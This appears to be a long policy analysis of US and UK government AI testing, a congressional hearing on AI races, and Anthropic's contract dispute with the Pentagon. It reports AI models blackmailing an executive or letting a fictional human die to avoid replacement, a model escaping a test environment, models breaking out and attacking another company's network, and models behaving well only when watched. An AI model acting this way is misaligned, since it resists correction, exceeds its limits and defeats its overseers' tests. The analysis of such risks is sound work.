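Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* that he said showed the last of humankind fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He described the army as a form of AGI and said China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us at every turn".

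The same system can't pose both dangers at once, because the machines in the film obey no government, whereas China would need firm control of an AGI to spy on Americans with it. Within a few sentences, Krishnamoorthi had absorbed the risk of losing control of AI into the threat from China. But he also said that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released until people knew it was safe, and that he was working on an AGI Safety Act to require alignment with human values. His proposals would therefore bind American companies, even though he had presented the threat as Chinese.

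Beall, a co-author of the Gladstone report on weaponization and loss of control, tried to separate the two dangers. He said the United States was in two races, a familiar one with China for commercial and military advantage and another towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". For the first he recommended tighter protection of American technology, deregulation and faster deployment. For the second he asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risks of loss of control and weaponization, and to consider a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent.

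In his blunter written statement, Beall (2025) wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that the world might need a treaty. He left out both points when he spoke, and instead promised to say what would "assure American victory". He may have done so out of tact or for lack of time, but committee members who only listened heard a more competitive version of his argument. His two races are also harder to separate than he suggested. They involve the same companies, chips and models, so speeding up the commercial race brings superintelligence closer.

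Clark mainly argued that winning the race was "necessary, but not sufficient", because AI also had to be safe. He described an experiment in which Anthropic made its model Claude Opus 4 an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark stressed that the test was extreme and artificial, and that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly. In his written testimony, he concluded that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China".

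That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment, which was about an American model. Clark had a fair point that American companies look for such behaviour and publish what they find, so outsiders at least hear about it. But finding a fault is not enough to manage it, and he offered no evidence that anyone knew how to remove it reliably.

Fourteen members asked questions, and four of them raised the possibility of an AI acting against its makers:

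- **Krishnamoorthi** asked about another Anthropic experiment, in which a model let a fictional human die to avoid being replaced. Clark confirmed it. The congressman thanked him and finished.
- **Neal Dunn**, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry about the blackmail. Clark said no, because American companies publish their safety research, and added that severe risks could come from Chinese models, where such behaviour would stay hidden. Dunn then asked about sleeper agents in Chinese AI. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," he said after the answer.
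- **Jill Tokuda**, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, "including our own", might lose control and create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. She had run out of time, so she requested written answers.
- **Nathaniel Moran**, a Texas Republican, asked about AI that does its own research, and where the line was that China must not cross. Beall replied that the danger starts when an AI can build its own successors, a line that applies to any country. Moran agreed it was critical, and said that "we have to win this race".

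Tokuda's question was the closest to the original concern, but nobody answered it aloud. The members still came closer to discussing misalignment than the House cybersecurity subcommittee did a year later. The experiments were a large part of the reason, because an assistant that blackmails someone is much easier to picture than a misspecified goal.

The members were most direct about speed. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that safety and speed seemed to be "conflicting values", and asked how far safety work might hurt America's chances. Clark said there had been no trade-off so far, and that safety would help sell American AI just as airbags and seat belts had helped sell cars. Johnson put the question to Mahnken, who answered "Absolutely. Absolutely." Mahnken feared that Americans would worry too much about everything that could go wrong, and suspected that nobody in China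 was having a similar conversation.

Clark's comparison holds for the faults that customers notice. Buyers will avoid a model that blackmails them, but they have less reason to pay for research into whether a model is hiding its goals. Clark was less sure later, when Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked about compulsory outside checks on high-risk systems. Clark said the question illustrated the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible". He thought it was too early to require such checks, and wanted government and industry to agree on standard tests first, ideally within a year.

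### Leading without hurrying

Supporters of the race have a strong argument against the United States slowing down alone, which is that China could continue anyway. An uncontrollable system would be just as dangerous if a Chinese laboratory built it, and a country that had fallen behind would have less say over how others built theirs. Aschenbrenner points to nuclear weapons, where the United States used its lead to promote a global nonproliferation system. On this view, a lead is worth having even if no American government ever uses it to take more time for safety work.

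The reply is an argument for leading, which doesn't always require going faster. Beall told the committee that what matters is the relative speed of the two countries, and that the United States could also slow China down. Guarding model weights and enforcing chip controls both widen the gap without speeding up any American developer. Going faster may not help much against a country that copies. Mahnken had described China as a "fast follower", and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, pointed out that a fast follower will follow at the faster pace.

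Efforts to slow China also have limits. Beall cited an estimate that smugglers had brought 100,000 advanced chips into China in one year, and export controls have given Chinese companies a reason to make their own. A government that relied entirely on the controls could have a shorter lead than it thought. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some margin, but not for a rule against ever slowing down, because a lead meant to give time for safety work is wasted if nobody may use it. Krishnamoorthi wanted proof of safety before release, but no witness or member named a test result that should make an American company stop training a model.

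## What government AI testers examine, and what they publish

If a test result ever leads a government to stop a dangerous model, it will probably come from one of two small offices. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, and the US Commerce Department soon created an institute with the same name inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. Both governments dropped "safety" from the names in 2025. AISI became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American office became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Officials' decisions about which dangers to test for and who may read the results have affected what outsiders can learn about misaligned AI more than the widely noticed name changes have.

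### Two lists of dangers

AISI began with four subjects: misuse, harm to society, the security of AI systems themselves, and loss of control. When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name, he said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Loss of control remained one of its subjects. In April 2025 AISI researchers published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether an AI agent can copy itself. RepliBench divides the task into getting money and computing power, copying out the model's weights, starting the copy on another machine, and keeping it running. The researchers concluded that none of the five models they tested was a credible threat yet, although the models could do many of the component tasks. AISI has also funded alignment research through grants.

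Biden's 2024 memorandum included "system autonomy", meaning loss of control, among the institute's four risks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote new instructions in June 2025. Their current version, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, directs the office to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", omitting only system autonomy from the earlier four.

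An office that tests only for "demonstrable" risks is unlikely to find the first evidence of a new risk if "demonstrable" means already demonstrated. Anthropic, for example, needed months of testing before it could demonstrate a biological risk in 2023.

Lutnick also added to the office's tasks, which now include comparing American systems with those of adversaries, opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation, and looking for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems. The search for backdoors addresses the America First Policy Institute's worry about Chinese sleeper agents, but it would not cover an American model that had learned by itself to hide its aims. According to NIST (2026), the office's focus areas in March 2026 were the adoption of AI at home, conditions for selling it abroad, competition with China, secure deployment and protection from adversaries.

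By October 2026 the office had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", so recent American documents use the phrase for ordinary AI agents as well as for the far more capable systems that researchers mean by it. The older abbreviation, CAISI, is less confusing.

| | AISI (Britain) | CAISI (United States) |
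|---|---|---|
| Dangers on the early list | Misuse, harm to society, insecure systems, loss of control | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, "system autonomy" |
| Change in 2025 | More on crime, nothing on bias or free speech | More on China and foreign backdoors |
| Loss of control | Still on the list | Off the list, though it reappears in guidance |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million from Congress, plus a loan |
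| People | More than 100 technical staff by 2025 | A very small office, with an acting director |

An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan, for a total of about $15 million in 2026, which would be closer to a fifth. CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job after four days in April, according to an August 2026 letter to Lutnick from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July.

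### What the offices actually published

The American institute's work was narrower than its original name suggested. In late 2024, it and AISI published joint tests of two unreleased models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered biology, hacking and software development, but not whether either model would resist correction. The institute's main draft guidance for developers, which NIST lists among the institute's early work, dealt with misuse. Lutnick's list was therefore a fairly accurate description of what the office was already doing, and the office mostly lost permission to work on misalignment, which it had barely started to do.

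The choice of models in the published evaluations did change. In NIST's list of the office's work, the evaluations of individual models since the 2025 renaming are all of Chinese models, from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. The list includes an item about collaborating with American developers, but no evaluation of an American model like those of 2024.

A joint report from July 2026, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is a good example of how the testers work. They gave Moonshot's model Kimi K3 two main tasks:

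- **Turning a flaw into an attack.** The test uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The last stage is running any code the attacker likes on the target. K3 never got that far, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
- **Attacking a simulated company.** The network has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts.

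The testers also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. Because the testers published the counts, outsiders can interpret the results. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate as high as about 45%. Even if the true rate is 10%, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

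But the testers had told K3 to attack, so the scores showed little about what it would do unasked. According to Khanna's letter, outside researchers reported in August that K3 had escaped from a testing environment and reached the open internet. One researcher described K3 as "very good at following a goal by any means necessary".

The report also omits the names of the leading American models. It shows that a Chinese model reached step 17 but doesn't identify the American model that reached step 28.5. Earlier that month, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) did name one, comparing the Chinese model's hacking ability with that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. UK AISI has published results for named models whose weights anyone can download, including scores for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on both short hacking exercises and full simulated attacks.

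### Loss of control comes back as incident response

The choice of which danger to test for greatly affects what testers measure. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a draft from the US agency NIST in autumn 2026, is about measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives a person. It is open for comment until February 2027. If 10 of 50 novices complete a laboratory task without a model and 25 of 50 complete it with one, the uplift is 30 percentage points. Uplift is a sensible measure of misuse, but it cannot detect an agent that acts against everybody's wishes, because such an agent is not helping anyone.

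The other is much closer to the alignment problem. In October CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that breach the limits its operator has set, including those meant to ensure human oversight. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. This is probably the clearest official American description of the problem, since it explicitly excludes actions directed by a foreign enemy.

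The agencies advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, protect the monitoring systems, and check that containment works before letting an agent resume. All ten practices are voluntary and draw heavily on NIST's cybersecurity guidance. They deal mainly with containing and responding to an agent that misbehaves, and they do not require the government to find out which models are likely to misbehave.

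The timing suggests that the subject returned because of an incident in July, when OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and compromised another company's network without being told to, according to a letter from five Democratic senators (U.S. Senate, 2026). It took an accident to demonstrate loss of control. The agencies advise companies to notify the government and share information publicly after such an incident, but by then the government was publishing less of its own information.

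### Executive Order 14409

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave the most important new testing to the NSA. The White House gave officials 60 days to build a classified process for measuring "advanced cyber capabilities" and to design a voluntary framework for developers. If the NSA's director designates a model as "covered", its developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

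Trump wanted to defend government and private computer systems against "external threats", protect American technology from theft, and prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. He did not mention biological weapons or loss of control. The Congressional Research Service notes that he treated AI as both a strategic asset and an "emerging attack vector".

Classifying the tests makes sense for security, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help someone else do it. But it also means that researchers without clearance cannot check the threshold or the scores. Officials may share assessments with these researchers "as appropriate", though the researchers have no right to see anything.

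In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects to the NSA's director both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it, because no outsider with technical expertise can catch a mistake. Liu suggests bringing in government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and take no money from AI developers. This would add a second opinion while keeping the tests classified, but it would also take more time, which could be a problem if the whole review lasts only 30 days.

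### The halt to CAISI's reports

A week after the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. According to Gizmodo's account of the story, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CAISI would continue testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials reportedly complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

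The *Journal* connected the halt with growing national security concerns, but no official seems to have publicly given a specific reason. Khanna was still asking Lutnick for one in August. In a letter of 26 June, Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, had supported the NSA's new role but had already asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

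CAISI published its reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and a later Z.ai model after the halt, along with its guidance on control incidents, so the Associated Press was not quite right to say in November that it had stopped publishing. By the time of the halt, the public had already gone without full evaluations of American models for well over a year. The halt removed the chance that CAISI would resume them just as the models became capable of serious attacks.

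CAISI's testing of Chinese models may also have narrowed. Khanna cited reports that its latest evaluations no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although Trump's 2025 AI plan told the office to test Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points". Here "alignment" means agreement with a party line. Khanna also mentioned reports that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. Without them, outside researchers cannot easily tell what access the government has, or what it promised in return.

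### Eighteen days in June

On Friday 12 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The presenter of PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* called the move unprecedented. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

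In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, published in the national security magazine *War on the Rocks*, Martijn Rasser (2026) writes that Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a "jailbreak", a way past the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary, and the order followed about a day later. Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. It is unclear whether anyone independent had confirmed the finding. Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in March, and Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity.

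The legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, along with rules on "deemed exports". Under these rules, a company that shows controlled blueprints to a foreign engineer in a Texas factory counts as exporting them. It is unclear whether the rules also cover a foreigner who types a question into a model on American servers. According to an analysis on the *Harvard Law Review*'s site, which Rasser cites, the software itself stays in the country. On 23 June one of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's legal authority.

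The licence requirement was also in tension with Executive Order 14409, in which Trump had stated ten days earlier that nothing in the section on frontier models authorized compulsory licensing for their release. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because Lutnick was using a different law. The U.S. Senate letter asks the administration to explain how they fit together.

Outside researchers lost access to two of the world's most capable models for 18 days, or two weeks if they worked for a trusted partner. They could not test the alleged jailbreak or study anything else about the models. The government did not publish the evidence, so other developers learned little about how to avoid the same fault. In their letter, the senators worried more about lost customers, noting that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the shutdown.

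The government took its most forceful action against a frontier model over possible misuse by foreigners. The response appears to have been much milder when OpenAI's models attacked another company on their own in July. The senators described both episodes but mentioned no comparable order in the July case. One difference is that the government already had a law for keeping technology from foreigners, although it fitted poorly, and had none for a model that exceeds its instructions. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency with its own emergency powers and proportionate remedies, in part because the June decision seemed to rest on one company's unverified claim about another.

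### The framework nobody could read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the tests assess whether models can carry out cyberattacks, and that developers can decline to take part. The next day, Tucker (2026) wrote in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the safety measures officials and companies were discussing were secret. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House still had not released the framework.

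By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over the AI testing framework, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The group obtained an agreement in September, but the national cyber director's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

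Classification is a weaker excuse for withholding the framework than for withholding the tests. In his order, Trump called for a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework, but did not ask for the framework to be secret. Officials could have withheld the exercises and scores while publishing the rules on who tests a model, how long testing takes, what happens if the model does badly, and how a developer can appeal. Researchers also don't know how officials choose trusted partners, so a university laboratory that wants early access to study a model's behaviour cannot tell whether it would qualify.

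In November the Associated Press (AP) reported that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two unnamed former officials. The White House gave no security reason for the change and did not answer specific questions about CAISI. Some people told the AP that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Others feared that officials would soften CAISI's findings to please the industry. That fear is harder to dismiss when the findings are secret, because outsiders who never see a report cannot tell whether someone has changed it.

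In September, Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration has not said how it will check that they comply.

### What should stay secret?

Testers have good reasons to keep some results from the public. Detailed findings may describe a working attack, or identify the step at which a novice trying to make a pathogen usually fails. Testers may need classified knowledge even to write the questions. Companies also have secrets to protect. CAISI and AISI tested the American models in the Kimi K3 report with some safeguards switched off, and a developer that risked public embarrassment with every test might stop cooperating, since testing is voluntary. Publishing the questions can also make a test less reliable, because they can end up in training data and later models may get high scores from having seen the answers.

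Errors in a secret result are hard to correct. Other researchers cannot repeat the test or check whether its designers told the model too much. Voters and members of Congress cannot judge whether the government acted on a warning. The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. The comparison is imperfect because the agency can buy a car from a dealer, while an AI tester needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. That makes some confidentiality reasonable before release, but it is not a reason to keep the results secret afterwards.

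The balance depends on what the testers have found.

| Information | Main risk of publishing it | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks or weapon instructions | Criminals copy them | A few defenders, who can receive them privately |
| Test questions | Later models train on them | Researchers who want to repeat the test |
| Scores, with margins of error | Embarrassment for the developer | Customers, Congress and rival testers |
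| Signs that a model deceives its overseers | Later models may learn to recognize the test | Every developer whose models might do the same |
| Rules for choosing which models to test | Developers aim just below the threshold | Companies, courts and the public |

Secrecy is much easier to defend for working attacks and weapon instructions than for evidence of misalignment. A terrorist gains little from learning that a model behaves better when it detects a test, but a rival developer could look for the same fault in its own systems. Anthropic's published blackmail experiment was useful for this reason. If the NSA had found the same behavior in a classified test, university alignment researchers would probably not have heard of it. Many are foreign nationals, who generally cannot get an American security clearance.

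A model that has read a description of such a test may recognize it the next time. To avoid this, testers can publish the result and the general method but withhold the exact scenarios. They already do something similar with hacking tests. The Kimi K3 report gives scores, numbers of attempts and margins of error, but no working attacks.

Software may also reduce the conflict. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops tools for studying data and models without seeing them directly. In principle, a researcher could use such tools to run a deception test on an unreleased model without obtaining its weights or showing the developer the questions, but would still need permission to publish the results.

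## What "safety" means in military procurement

A test can show how often a model makes mistakes or misleads people, but someone still has to decide whether the result is good enough for a particular job. Armed forces have made such decisions about aircraft, missiles and software for decades. They call this work "safety", but alignment researchers use the word differently. AI companies use it in a third sense when they prohibit certain uses of a model on safety grounds.

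### A model that helps choose targets

Under MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's main safety standard, engineers list a system's hazards, meaning the ways it could kill people or destroy equipment. They rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, and change the design until the remaining risk is low enough. An official then has to accept that risk, and greater risks need a more senior official. Alignment, by contrast, concerns the goals a system pursues. A supplier's limits on use are promises the customer makes in a contract, and they may have nothing to do with any fault in the product.

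Suppose a language model reads drone reports and intercepted messages, then gives an officer a ranked list of targets. The army allows the model to wrongly list a protected site, such as a hospital, at most once in 10,000 entries. Three hypothetical models show how a system can be safe in one sense and unsafe in another.

| Model | Error threshold | Intended goal | Supplier's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
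| A looks for enemy forces as intended, but lists a hospital once in 200 entries | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| B errs once in 20,000 entries in tests. In the field it leaves out evidence that might make an officer hesitate, because training rewarded it for lists that officers approved | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| C is accurate and candid, but its supplier requires an officer to approve every strike, and the army wants it to fire by itself | Passes | Passes | Fails |

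Model A's error rate is 50 times the limit, although nothing is wrong with its goals. Model B may be the most dangerous one to buy because its test record looks so good. The problem with Model C is a disagreement between buyer and seller, which engineers cannot solve. The army's plan for Model C would need a new safety assessment in any case, because the limit of one error in 10,000 assumed that an officer would catch some of the errors, and the model would fire by itself, with no officer to check it.

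### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that confusing these meanings is dangerous for the armed forces themselves. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, which he thought was close to the everyday risks people normally accept. He believed that in a democracy, experts should estimate a risk, and the public and its representatives should decide how much of it to tolerate.

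Nobody has set a comparable threshold for AI. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies and AI safety organizations have substituted their own judgements and disguised the change with familiar terms. They call this "safety revisionism". The story of an arms race then becomes a reason to accept more risk, since any delay seems to help China. But Khlaaf and West point out that the United States developed its nuclear thresholds during a real arms race with the Soviet Union.

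Much of their evidence concerns vocabulary.

| Term | Established meaning | Newer meaning in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping a system from harming people, property or the environment in a given setting | Steering a model towards human goals, or stopping its capabilities from spreading |
| Safety case | An argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one specific use | A source of targets, or a claim that a model will not undermine its developer's safeguards |
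| Red-teaming | A staged attack to find out whether an organization detects it and responds | Probing a model for harmful answers |

The change matters most for safety cases. A traditional safety case has to meet a preset threshold, which can be a number. Khlaaf and West give the example of Safety Integrity Levels, a scale for protective functions such as an emergency shutdown. At the lowest level the function may fail up to 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest no more than 0.01%. By contrast, a company's promise that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" includes no number, doesn't define catastrophe and isn't tied to a particular use. Aviation regulators do not certify a "generic" vehicle, and Khlaaf and West think it equally pointless to certify a general-purpose model for war on the grounds that it solves puzzles well.

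The Pentagon's Task Force Lima was supposed to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence. According to Khlaaf and West, it relied on capability evaluations instead of building on military safety practice, and its work led to a new office for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They contrast this with a warning from the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and were not recommended for operational use.

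The terms have clearly drifted in meaning, and a procurement officer who reads "safety case" in a company's policy could easily assume it means more than it does. But Khlaaf and West offer little evidence that a particular model entered service because such a term hid a failure. They also group safety organizations with the companies, although some of these, including the Future of Life Institute, asked for stricter military testing in 2020.

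The arms-race part of the argument is stronger. The National Security Commission's chapter on justified confidence had already treated safety mainly as a way to get AI into the field. Vice President JD Vance went further in 2025, saying that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He was dismissing the newer vocabulary rather than using it as cover. Khlaaf and West reply that this is part of the damage, because once people associate "safety" with speculation about AI, they can dismiss it, and the engineering that keeps weapons and power plants reliable may be lost too.

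### Models that behave well when watched

Alignment researchers have a good reply. The older methods assume that a system behaves in the field as it does in trials, and a deceptive system would not. Under that assumption, testers need about 30 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than 10% of the time, and about 30,000 to show that it fails no more than 0.01% of the time. The assumption is safe for a worn valve, but an AI model may recognize a test and behave differently. If Model B can do this, another 30,000 trials without a failure will reveal very little about how it treats officers in the field.

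Khlaaf and West regard much of the talk about models' intentions as speculative, but their definition of safety covers harm from any cause, including a system's own intent. An engineer could therefore list "model withholds evidence when nobody can check it" as a hazard of targeting software. One precaution would be a second program, from a different supplier, that reads the same reports and flags omissions. The engineers would need to measure how many omissions the second program misses. This approach resembles Google DeepMind's proposal to treat a model as an untrusted insider.

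The harder part is estimating the probability that a model is deceiving its testers. Nobody yet has a reliable way to do this, so an honest safety case for Model B would have to leave out the figure that the threshold requires. Khlaaf and West would presumably say that the army should not use the model to choose targets, and most alignment researchers would probably agree. The older standards put the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy the system, though they may not detect deception.

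### Two limits on Claude

The most important public fight over AI safety in the American armed forces was over a contract. The main source is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the mostly undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed these customers to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

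These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

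Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two limits. He said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. This is a safety engineer's argument, although Anthropic seems not to have specified what failure rate should lead the Pentagon to refuse the model, or how low the rate must be for the company to relent. On surveillance, he worried about government misuse, saying that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He added that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Mixing engineering and ethical arguments probably made it easier for officials to treat the whole position as political.

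The department's case was about who controls military operations. Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose and accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over those operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If so, a commander might have had to call the company during a battle. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court, argued that a company may decline the government's business but cannot embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto".

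### What the government did

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said he would otherwise label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

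The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, in a post that also attacked the company's politics. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed formal determinations under two laws. In a four-page memorandum giving the reasons, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also cited the company's statements to the press and an Anthropic executive's question about the use of Claude in a military operation.

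According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion, media reports linked that question to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department before it acted that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the two laws send challenges to different places.

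| | 2010 law (Section 3252) | 2018 law (Section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Court | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
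| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

### Two courts and two answers

Lin ruled that the 2010 law is aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and that a company that openly argues over contract terms is not a saboteur. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Anthropic cannot change a Claude model or switch it off once it is installed on the Pentagon's systems. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company to supply sound updates.

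Lin was not convinced. The day after Hegseth signed the determinations, Michael had emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair hearing. She also found that eight civilian agencies had acted unlawfully by dropping Claude on Trump's instructions. Government lawyers did not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorized it. But Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from another company.

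In April, the appeals court had declined to suspend the other determination while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's concern about judges managing how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao then upheld the determination. They read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive. In a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, they said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic cannot alter an installed model, but this did not help its case, because the Pentagon will need new versions and the company trains each one. The judges also held that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy of AI regulation.

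Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covers deliberate, deceptive subversion, and warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

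The rulings do not formally conflict, because the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them, but the government's wider measures against Anthropic are unlawful. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The judges had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that they would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

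### Was alignment at issue?

Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026) describes a dispute about "safety guardrails". The phrase could refer to Claude's training or to a clause in a contract, and the dispute began over the contract. Anthropic was in the position of Model C's supplier. Nobody accused Claude of being Model B, but Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons also raised the problem with Model A, a well-meaning system that makes too many mistakes.

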